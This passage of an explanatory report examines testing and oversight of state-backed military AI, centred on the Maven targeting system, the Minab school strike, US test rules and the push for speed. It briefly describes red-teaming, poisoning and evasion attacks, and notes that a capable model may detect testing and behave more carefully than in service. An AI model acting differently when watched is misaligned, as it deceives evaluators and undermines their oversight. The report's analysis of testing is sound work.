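# Safety, testing and oversight in state-backed AI programmes, and the prospects for common standards between states

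## What is a state-backed AI programme, and what do safety, evaluation and oversight mean in one?

A state-backed AI programme is a government-directed or government-funded effort to build, fund, buy or field artificial intelligence. The model may come from a state laboratory or a company. These programmes range from chatbots for civil servants to systems that help officers choose bombing targets. Two trends have pushed governments towards them. Governments worry about depending on foreign AI and want "sovereign" models of their own, and commercial AI firms have moved deeper into defence work. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), written for the London institute Chatham House, describes both trends.

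Safety in such a programme means keeping the harm a system does within limits that somebody has judged acceptable. It is less clear whose harm counts. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the operational testing of American military AI, lists accidents, mistakes and misuse that could harm "users, equipment, or other systems" as examples of safety problems. That phrase does not mention civilians near a target, although other American rules, including the law of war, protect them.

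A safeguard is any feature that limits harm, such as a refusal trained into the model, a filter on its output, a restriction on who may log in, a required human approval or an off switch. Testing and evaluation means measuring what a system does and judging from the results whether it is fit for its intended use. Oversight means review by someone with the authority to demand information and to delay, change or stop the programme, so an official who can only read test reports does not provide it.

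### Who builds and who pays

In the simplest arrangement, a state laboratory builds the model itself. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, has released its Falcon language models since 2023. State laboratories rarely build the most capable models, which come from companies.

A state can also pay companies to build a national model. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a contest to develop one, supplies the contestants with processors and drops teams at each stage. The Korea Times reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) that the ministry kept three teams in August 2026 and set aside about 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips for them for the second half of the year. The ministry expects to pick two finalists in February, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*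 (Lee, 2026).

A state can also buy AI products already on the market. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's central portal for AI tools, offers staff Google's Gemini and products from OpenAI and xAI, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, an article on the Pentagon's AI chief.

Finally, a military can commission a system for its own purposes. The largest current example is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps to help commanders find and strike targets. Its ownership is unclear. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, calls it government-owned software developed by the data company Palantir. Stanley, in a demonstration quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product",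 which sounds more like a subscription. The difference matters for testing, because a military that subscribes to a system rather than owns it can examine it only as far as the contract allows.

The arrangements also overlap. In March 2026 Maven contained Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic there. So one company trains the model, another builds the system around it, and the military uses the result. Each may have tested its own part without anyone having tested the whole system. The American manual tries to deal with this through procurement. Under it, test organisations are to work with the programme manager to write access to training data and model details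 into the contract. Without such a clause, they can study only the model's outputs.

### One system, from model to strike

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in surveillance footage, so that analysts would not have to watch screens for sixteen hours a day. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven's successor had more than 100,000 users by September 2026.

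The chain starts with models, some of which recognise objects in images. The language model, according to Military Times, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Palantir's software connects these models to data feeds, databases and maps. In Stanley's demonstration, a user clicks on an object to turn it into a "detection", which moves into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action and helps to identify the best weapon or aircraft, and the user makes a selection and acts on it within the same system. Under American doctrine, a commander still decides whether to strike.

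Safeguards, tests and reviews enter at different points along this chain.

| Stage | Safeguard | Test | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained refusals; the developer's usage policy | Scores on data that the model has not seen | Test team's judgement on whether to build on it |
| Integration | Limits on accounts and networks | The model together with its data feeds and hardware | Authorisation to operate |
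| Field use | Commander's decision to strike | Trials with real users; monitoring after fielding | Legal review, target vetting, civilian-harm review |

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials, and as of late September the Pentagon had not released its own report.

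Years earlier, American intelligence had listed the site as a military compound. Walls separated the school from the base by about 2017, and an analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the main target database. Maven received the old classification and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. Preparing target lists had once taken hours but now took minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

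All of this could have happened without a model malfunctioning. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans and not AI, while officials cited by the Los Angeles Times named overreliance on AI as one cause among several. These views are closer than they seem, because the software may have worked as designed even though the larger system that fires missiles failed badly. That system includes the software, the database, the staff and their beliefs about what the software checks.

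A model can also do well in the laboratory and badly outside it. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting tool was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence; the general who disclosed this blamed the training data. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old, and today's models may do much better. But defense officials credit Maven with helping them find and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in four days, and even a 1% error rate across 2,000 targets would mean twenty wrong ones.

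This is why a score for the model cannot replace a test of the system. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in a 2025 report on military testing that technical measures may not reflect how systems or their parts perform in operations. In CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), American, Chinese, Indian and European experts had similarly recommended testing both the components and the complete system, under conditions as close as possible to actual use.

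### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose an army orders a detector to find missile launchers in drone footage. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the detector, so that faults can be found early and fixed. Testers might add fog to the footage and discover that the detector now misses half the launchers. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and small changes in the input can alter them.

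In operational testing, real users try the system in conditions close to those of actual use, for example with tired analysts on a night exercise while an opposing team jams the video link. Under the American manual, testers may examine the model alone, but must also examine it within the larger system and while its operators are using it. They also withhold an independent set of test data from the developers so that nobody can tune the model to it. As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI, so it did not cover a language model that ranks targets, though it could cover the image detectors used alongside it.

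Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. If the contract requires a detector to find 90% of launchers from 3,000 metres, verification tests whether it does. Validation checks whether the system suits the job. A detector that meets its specification on uncovered launchers may still miss those an enemy hides under nets. Arms-control specialists also use "verification" to mean checking whether a state keeps a treaty, for which "compliance checking" is a clearer name.

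Validation applies only to a particular use, and a system's use can change. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) distinguished a platform for sharing information from one for command and control, and wondered which Maven would become. Evidence that Maven works well for sharing information would be weak evidence that it works well for command and control.

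In red-teaming, people play the adversary and try to make a system fail. They might paint a lorry so that the detector misidentifies it as a launcher, or get a language model to answer requests it is meant to refuse.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Korean startup Motif's model scored 47 on one such index, against 37, 35 and 31 for its three rivals. The ministry still eliminated Motif. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points in the ministry's evaluation, and expert and user assessments counted for the rest.

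An authorisation to operate is an official's formal decision that a system may run on a government network despite any remaining security risk. At the Pentagon, getting one can take up to 18 months. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the authorising role for Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The authorisation mainly concerns security and does not establish that the system recommends the right targets.

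### When the state judges its own programme

A state can be the customer, developer, regulator and judge of the same AI programme. Companies also test their own products and have an obvious interest in favourable results, but an aircraft maker, for example, also faces a regulator it does not control and customers who can buy elsewhere.

The Korean contest is a mild example of this. The ministry pays for the models, sets the criteria and awards the points. When Motif objected to its elimination and asked for detailed scores, the same ministry was to decide on the objection within 15 days. The ministry said it eliminated Motif for weaker usability, which is a reasonable criterion for a national model. Nothing in the reporting shows that it judged unfairly, but outsiders cannot check without the individual scores.

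In the Maven programme the roles are less separate. In his memo, Feinberg put the programme office inside the Chief Digital and AI Office, which under the manual also issues guidance on how to test military AI. The research and engineering office, which received the authorising role, approves developmental test plans for some of the largest programmes. Feinberg also asked that office to adjust the transition timetable wherever a task would interfere with delivering Maven to the forces.

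Governments know about this problem and separate some of the roles. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) sits outside the programmes and must by law report each year. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office's head describes its mission as "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations". Legislatures, auditors and courts can also ask questions. How much these bodies achieve depends on their staff, their access and whether anyone has to wait for their conclusions before going ahead.

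A state has two further powers that no company has. It can classify its test results, often with good reason, since a public list of the conditions in which a detector fails would help an enemy hide. But this secrecy can also hide embarrassing results. The Pentagon cited operational security when DefenseScoop asked about the Maven transition, which the former official found hard to reconcile with the strike videos the defence secretary was posting online. A state can also exempt itself from its own laws, as the European Union did for military systems in its AI Act.

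### Rule, compliance and outcome

Different evidence is needed to show that a rule exists, that people follow it, and that following it makes a system safer. A published manual shows only that the rule exists. Checking whether people follow it requires test records, audits or testimony, and checking whether it improves safety requires some comparison, such as the number of errors that reviewers catch when they do look.

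When missiles hit a school in Minab, American doctrine provided for target vetting, a check on the intelligence behind a target, but did not require it, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Review by a civilian-harm team was also routine but not mandatory. No member of such a team looked at the Minab site. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and planners had left the group out. It remains unclear whether anyone vetted the target. On this account, skipping the civilian-harm review broke no rule, so the strike could have received a perfect compliance score.

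The Los Angeles Times leaves open whether the review would have helped. There is some reason to doubt it, because analysts had reviewed the building several times and nobody had corrected the database. Still, a civilian-harm team maps the civilian surroundings of a target, and a competent check had a fair chance of finding the school, which had its own website and a painted playground visible in commercial satellite images.

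The same three questions apply to the changes made since then. Feinberg promised in his memo that Maven's new status as a permanent budget programme would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", which is a commitment to have rules. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One unnamed person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. That is some evidence about outcomes, but nobody has published how many errors the feature catches or misses.

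## How should an AI system be tested before and after a government puts it to use?

Only a planned test can show how good a check like Palantir's is. The testers need targets whose true status they already know, a count of the mistakes, and a limit on mistakes, set beforehand. The Pentagon's 2024 manual and 2025 guidebook give a fairly complete procedure for this, at least for older kinds of AI. International experts spent nearly two years agreeing on 22 practices, summarised by CNAS, that cover much the same steps. Their list is useful for finding gaps in a programme. But no practice in the summary contains a number, so a government could follow all 22 and still field a system that fails often.

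### Deciding what counts as failure

Testing starts with a decision about what the system is for and how often it may fail. Suppose the detector that looks for missile launchers in drone footage is tested on footage containing 100 launchers, and it raises 120 alarms, of which 90 are right. Its recall, the share of real launchers it finds, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is 75%. Engineers can usually raise one figure by letting the other fall, so somebody has to decide whether missing a launcher is worse than mistaking a lorry for one. That depends on how the detector is used, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes if the detector only points analysts to interesting footage but may kill people if it feeds a strike list.

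The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to include accuracy, precision and recall, but each programme's own requirements set the acceptable values. The experts' list calls for clear performance indicators but doesn't suggest who should set them or how strict they should be. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) found that the American armed services have no joint standard for acceptable risk, valid test methods or the number of trials. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine faults, the Navy can test the same model for ship turbines without reading the Air Force's evidence.

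The manual recommends keeping a test set that developers never see, with familiar cases, unfamiliar ones and some faulty inputs, and adding to it over time. For the launcher detector, the set might include footage of a region the developers never saw, launchers under snow, decoys, and an hour from a camera with a dirty lens. The experts' advice to test in conditions close to actual use is sound, but it gives a programme no way to tell whether the conditions are close enough. The manual is somewhat more helpful, suggesting that programmes measure how far the test data differ from the training data and how well they match the place where the system will work.

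### Testing the model, the system and its users

Engineers can test most machines at a range of conditions and estimate how they will perform in between. An aircraft that flies well at 5,000 and 6,000 metres will almost certainly fly well at 5,500. Physicists know where the exceptions are, such as the sudden changes near the speed of sound. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that engineers can't rely on such estimates for machine-learning models, because their errors follow no predictable distribution. Failures can occur in the middle of the normal range as well as at its edges, and there is no theory for predicting where.

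The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A conventional spread of test conditions may be enough to measure the average, but testers need to search for the worst case. They alter the input, see what the model does, and use the result to choose the next input, until the model fails. In some cases mathematicians can also prove a limit on how wrong a model can be.

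The next step is to test the integrated system. Engineers may have to compress a model to fit the computer on a drone, which can change its behaviour. Errors also add up when one model feeds another. Suppose one model transcribes an intercepted call, another translates it and a third ranks the speaker as a target. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. After Minab, a tester of targeting software would also want to give it a database entry that is ten years out of date and see whether anything flags it.

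Then real operators use the system. Under the manual, testers check whether users can predict what it will do, whether they notice odd behaviour in time, and how much work the system can handle. People can trust a machine too little. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes an experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which test pilots could override an AI that flew air combat. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Too much trust is harder to spot, since an operator who accepts every recommendation appears to perform well as long as the machine is right. Testers can plant wrong recommendations in the exercise and count how many the operators catch. On this subject, the experts' list includes only the advice that testers should treat human-machine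 teaming as integral to the design of a test.

Finally, testers should attack the system. An enemy might add mislabelled images to the training data (poisoning), paint a launcher so that the detector overlooks it (evasion), or question a model until it reveals information (extraction). Courtney complains that the manual does not make such attacks a formal phase of model testing, and they are indeed optional when the model is tested on its own. But the manual requires all of them in live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives and how lethal it is. Even a good result would offer limited reassurance, because NIST, the American standards agency, concedes in guidance Courtney quotes that attacks on AI currently outnumber and overpower the defences.

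### Release, monitoring and retesting

An official then has to decide whether to release the system, for which uses and with which restrictions. The Pentagon requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before they are fielded. According to the guidebook, the reviewers check that the testing was complete and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it goes wrong. Software that only recommends targets would probably not need that review, since an officer still makes the decision.

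The experts' list is vaguest on this point. It recommends that states follow the precautionary principle, with "caution, pause, and review", until they have more experience of military AI. It does not specify who may order a pause, what result should trigger one, or what would end it. Perhaps American and Chinese experts could not have agreed on a more specific text. Three of the 22 practices call on governments only to "consider" something.

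After a system is released, its inputs can drift away from those used in the tests, for example because the enemy repaints its launchers or the air force buys a new camera. The manual requires test organisations to help detect such drift early, and to support automatic alerts and a way to go back to an earlier version. Detection is hard because someone has to compare the system's output with the truth, and in a war the truth about a target may not be known for months, if ever. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, there is no consensus on how often to re-examine a deployed model. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported on a congressional proposal from October to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors whose models the Pentagon already uses.

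After every update, someone must decide how much to test again. At a minimum, testers rerun the old tests to see whether a fix has broken something that used to work. The manual requires the programme manager to decide in advance what will trigger a new round of testing. The experts' list includes reviewing hazards again when a system moves to a new setting or its surroundings change significantly. That practice does not mention new versions of the model, even though one can suddenly change a system's behaviour while the battlefield stays the same. Another practice describes testing as a continual process, but a programme could satisfy that with very little testing.

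### How many trials does a rare failure take?

Suppose a system fails at a true rate *p*, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who have seen *n* clean trials can ask how high *p* could be before such a run of luck becomes implausible. If they draw the line at a 5% chance, they set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solve:

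*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a system's failure rate is about 3%, so the system could still fail once in every 34 uses. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

Realistic trials are slow, because someone has to fly the drone, hide the launcher and assemble the analysts. At ten a day, 299 trials take 30 days and 2,995 take 300. The table compares these numbers with the "safety integrity levels" that engineers use for safety equipment such as an emergency shut-off. The bands come from *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), and the other figures are simple calculations. The comparison is loose, because a targeting system differs from a shut-off valve, but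 it roughly shows what other industries expect.

| Safety integrity level | Failures per use | Clean trials needed to show a rate below the top of the band | Days at ten trials a day | Errors a day at the top of the band, with 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 | 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,996 (over eight years) | 0.1 |

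The last column shows how an error rate that sounds low can still produce many errors. A thousand recommendations a day roughly matches the number of targets American forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran. A 1% error rate would mean an average of ten wrong recommendations a day, and the chance of a day without any would be about 1 in 23,000. If human reviewers caught nine out of ten, an average of one a day would still get through. At 0.1%, the system would average one error a day before review, and a little over a third of days would have none.

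Another problem is that a system can fail this test even if it meets the 1% limit. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow for one failure, but then they need 473 trials to support the same claim. A programme manager with a deadline therefore has a reason to prefer a smaller test and a vaguer conclusion.

These numbers are optimistic because real trials are rarely independent. If testers run ten trials a day for 30 days, all ten on a given day share the same weather, terrain, crew and camera. In the worst case, the ten succeed or fail together. The 300 trials then provide only as much information as 30, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 9.5%. The correct bound is usually somewhere between the two, but it is hard to know where.

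Trials are rarely representative either. If the launcher detector never fails in clear weather but fails 20% of the time in fog, and 5% of its real work takes place in fog, its overall failure rate is 1%. But if the test range has no fog that month, the detector will pass any number of trials. Testers can guard against this by setting a separate failure limit for each condition, but with ten conditions and a 1% limit for each, they need 2,990 trials without a failure, which would take about 300 days. An enemy makes the problem worse by seeking out fog, so a random sample of ordinary days won't represent the conditions the detector will face.

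Simulation lets testers run many more cases, since a computer can get through thousands overnight. But the resulting bound applies to the simulated world, so testers still need real trials to show that the simulation resembles the real one.

### Why general-purpose models strain the method

This procedure suits a detector that does one task. A large language model can summarise reports, draft orders and rank targets, and a low failure rate at one of these tasks is little evidence that it will do the others reliably. The Pentagon's guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves most of it to a later edition. It gives the example of ChatGPT, whose ability to write programs somewhat surprised its developers. Testers of such a model have to find out which tasks it can do reliably, in addition to measuring its performance on the task they had in mind.

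Summaries of intelligence reports are also harder to score than detections of launchers. A launcher is either there or not, but a good summary can take many forms, so experts have to grade it, and they do not always agree. If two graders agree only 95% of the time, they cannot measure a 1% failure rate with much confidence.

Models are so sensitive to small changes in input that testers may be unable to reproduce the exact conditions of an earlier trial, according to the guidebook. Two officers will rarely phrase the same question in the same way. If testers try each of 300 scenarios in five phrasings, the 1,500 answers will show how much wording matters, but they are not independent trials and do little to widen the range of situations tested. In their list, the experts ask for "special attention" to language models and name techniques such as fine-tuning and retrieval. Those are ways of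 building a model, and the summary gives no method for testing the result.

Updates may be the most serious practical problem. The Pentagon wants vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. That is just long enough to run 299 realistic trials without delays, and it leaves no time to write up the results. A 300-day test would still be running when the tenth monthly version arrived. Courtney reports that security approval alone usually takes the armed services three to six months. Congress has ordered a Pentagon team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, but by Courtney's account it is not due until June 2027.

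A capable model may also detect that it is being tested, and behave more carefully than it would in service. Test scenarios tend to be tidy, with invented place names and an unusually clear moral choice. Running more trials of the same kind would not help, because they would all share the same bias. Testers can reduce these cues by using real requests from the system's logs, and they can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in service. For a classified system, this requires giving testers access to the logs.

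Fluent answers also make it harder for the operator to catch errors. A detector puts a box around an object and shows a percentage, while a language model can supply a paragraph of reasons and a legal justification. Seeing that a well-written paragraph rests on a wrong fact takes expertise and time. The public evidence about military users is thin and mixed. The DARPA pilots trusted their machine too little, whereas some Central Command staff wrongly believed that Maven checked for old intelligence. Testers should therefore measure how often humans catch errors, with the actual users working at their actual pace, rather than assume a fixed rate.

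### Mystic Depot

On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for software that would partly address these problems. The project, called Mystic Depot, seeks an "evaluation harness", which feeds tasks to a model, records and scores the answers, and reports the results. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the harness should work with any vendor's product, on open networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. It should also take in new models automatically and keep monitoring them.

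The request covered much of the procedure above. The harness would simulate failing networks and run automated attacks. It would also test whether humans and AI together do better than either alone, according to the announcement quoted by the defence journalist Michael Peck. The agencies also wanted benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. According to ExecutiveGov, these should be hard to game, break a mission into measurable tasks and use open models to set a baseline.

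A tool like this would make retesting much easier. It could rerun thousands of cases each time a vendor released a new version, which a team running ten field trials a day could not do. It would help less with making tests representative, because validation depends on the particular use and the agencies asked for a harness that suits many programmes. Someone would still have to write good cases for each mission and check them against conditions in the field.

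Responses were due by 24 March. It is unclear whether the Defense Innovation Unit has chosen a vendor, or whether any programme has used the harness to reject a model. NIST has meanwhile set up its own evaluation platform. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that the platform grades models on exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train models specifically for the test.

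### Are benchmarks replacing safety engineering?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, think the whole approach is heading in the wrong direction. In an April 2025 paper, they accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the terms of safety engineering for something much weaker.

Their argument begins with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found formal risk analysis during the Cold War. He separated the technical question of how large a risk is from the political question of how much risk people will accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. Once society has set such a limit, engineers build a safety case, a structured argument,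 backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. They trace how each part could fail and what would happen next.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have adopted the terms of safety engineering but not its practice of setting a limit on acceptable risk. They criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to produce targets, when the target should come first and the case should show that the system meets it. They also object to company promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because the promises define neither "catastrophe" nor an acceptable probability of one. In cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders. In AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, often without a particular use in mind. Khlaaf and Myers West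 contrast general benchmarks with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and would not accept a score for vehicles in general.

They fear that the familiar vocabulary will mislead the military officials who have to approve these systems. An official who reads "safety case" may assume that somebody has analysed the hazards of the intended use. They also worry that when no elected body has set a limit, the developer's choice of test sets one in practice, including the number of deaths it allows.

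Much of this criticism is persuasive. The Pentagon's operational testing manual is closer to traditional engineering than to a benchmark, but it excludes generative AI, the kind that most worries Khlaaf and Myers West. Even some supporters of benchmarks accept part of the criticism. The Federation of American Scientists memo calls benchmarking one of the Pentagon's most critical tools, but says the department lacks standardised and enforceable safety benchmarks. It recommends tests for particular missions and regions instead of broad commercial scores.

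Other parts are harder to accept. The authors reject average human performance as a yardstick because machines fail in different ways from people. That is true, but a commander choosing between analysts and a detector still needs to know which makes more mistakes, and of what kind. Traditional assurance also relies on tracing faults through a design that engineers understand, and nobody can yet do that for a large neural network. Strictly applied, traditional assurance would probably keep language models out of targeting altogether. The authors may well welcome that result, but it would be a decision about whether to use the technology, which testing reforms alone would not settle.

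Critics of long, formal testing mainly argue that it finds faults too late. The best evidence for this view comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compares Pentagon policy with the practices of leading companies. These companies build the simplest version that would be useful to customers, test it, ask users about it and improve it in repeated cycles. They rely heavily on "digital twins", virtual copies of a product on which engineers can try changes before making them. The Pentagon's major weapons programmes mostly design first and test afterwards. The 79 programmes that GAO examined in June 2025 expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from about 10 years for a similar group in 2019.

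GAO found that this order of work delays repairs. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers had traditionally not shared their findings until the final report was signed, so known faults went unrepaired in the meantime. In nearly half of the programmes GAO reviewed, officials had not consulted testers when planning the purchase. Some Air Force testers then had to negotiate for an extra year to get data and models from the contractor. GAO says that testing tends to expose promises that were unrealistic from the start, and it does not blame testing itself for most delays.

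GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated cycles and collecting continuous feedback from users. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. MeriTalk, a trade outlet, reports that the rejection came from the Navy, which saw no need to require a formal plan for user feedback because programmes must already work with fleet operators under its policy.

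GAO's study is good evidence that late testing wastes time, but it does not show that iteration makes military AI safe. It covered weapons in general and compared policies with practices. None of the eight programmes it reviewed had used the companies' methods in testing, so GAO had no results to measure. Pentagon rules for software programmes already include more iteration than those for ships and aircraft, and much military AI is software. A company can also sell an imperfect first version because customers can return it and engineers can fix it, but the harm from a missile that hits a school cannot be undone.

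Iteration finds faults, but it does not by itself show how many are left. Each repair creates a new version, and 299 clean trials of the old version do not prove the same thing about the new one. It is probably sensible to iterate quickly in exercises and low-stakes office work, then freeze a version and put it through the long test before using it for irreversible decisions. That would take more testers, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts had reduced the capacity of the Pentagon's operational test office for oversight.

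## What has the United States' push for speed done to testing and oversight?

The cuts at the test office are part of a wider effort by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to field weapons and AI faster. The rules he inherited called for extensive testing. But almost all the rules written specifically for AI were department policy rather than law, so a defence secretary could change them without asking Congress.

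### The rules Hegseth inherited

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two bear directly on testing. The Pentagon defines a reliable system as one with well-defined uses, within which engineers keep testing it for as long as it is in service. A governable system is one that people can switch off when it misbehaves. In May 2021 a memo from the deputy secretary added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, which include setting up oversight bodies, training staff and writing responsible use into a system's formal requirements. A 2022 plan divided this work into 64 tasks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon wanted these measures to speed up adoption, reasoning that people use AI more readily if they have reason to trust it.

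The tenets had less force than orders. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's audit of them, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day." She added that the department had signalled that staff should implement them.

Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last publicly revised in 2023, is firmer. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and some semi-autonomous ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, programmes must test the hardware and software of these weapons. Operators must have training on the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, and controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators". Senior officials also review many of these weapons before the Pentagon fields them.

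Outsiders can't tell how well the review works or whether it has rejected any weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. The directive's scope is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

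The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements and told the Pentagon to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or weakened commanders' judgement over the use of force.

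### The memo of 9 January 2026

Hegseth had already set the direction in January, when he signed a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The strategy's premise is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins".

Three of the memo's orders affect testing directly. The first requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth made this a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that can deliver quickly has an advantage in winning the contract. The memo sets no matching criterion for test results, although it orders benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which Hegseth means the absence of ideological tuning.

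Another order is to eliminate "blockers". The list includes security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, and ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". That ending puts testing rules among the things to eliminate, which is how most readers have taken it. The sentence is badly written, though, and read literally it could refer to obstacles that prevent testers from doing their work.

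The third order creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could not waive the law of war or the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. On a plain reading, it could waive the tenets, parts of the 2024 testing manual and perhaps Directive 3000.09. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board and has supervised the Chief Digital and AI Office since August 2025. The under secretary's office also approves some developmental test plans. One official can therefore promote an AI project, approve its early test plan and waive a requirement that hinders it. It is unclear which requirements the board has waived.

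The memo also changes what managers must measure. Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects", including a network of AI agents for battle management and an effort to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project leaders report monthly on how fast their projects deploy. Across the department, officials are to decide future funding mainly by how much people use an AI system and by its "mission impact". Officials could count wrong recommendations when they assess that impact, but the memo does not require it, and usage is much easier to measure.

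The memo's most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define the last phrase. AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it, and in that sense Hegseth was accepting models that sometimes act against their users' intentions. Officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and in that sense he was accepting only that a project might go ahead before every office had agreed. The memo's other uses of "align" concern policies that agree with one another, and in a speech at SpaceX that month, quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth made the same point along with a complaint about slow committees. Both facts favour the second meaning. Still, a programme manager deciding whether an unreliable model is good enough could reasonably cite the line, and the memo sets no limit on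 how imperfect the alignment may be.

Finally, under the memo, contract officers must insist on "any lawful use" of the models they buy, which conflicts with the limits Anthropic wanted to keep.

### What GAO learned from ten AI projects

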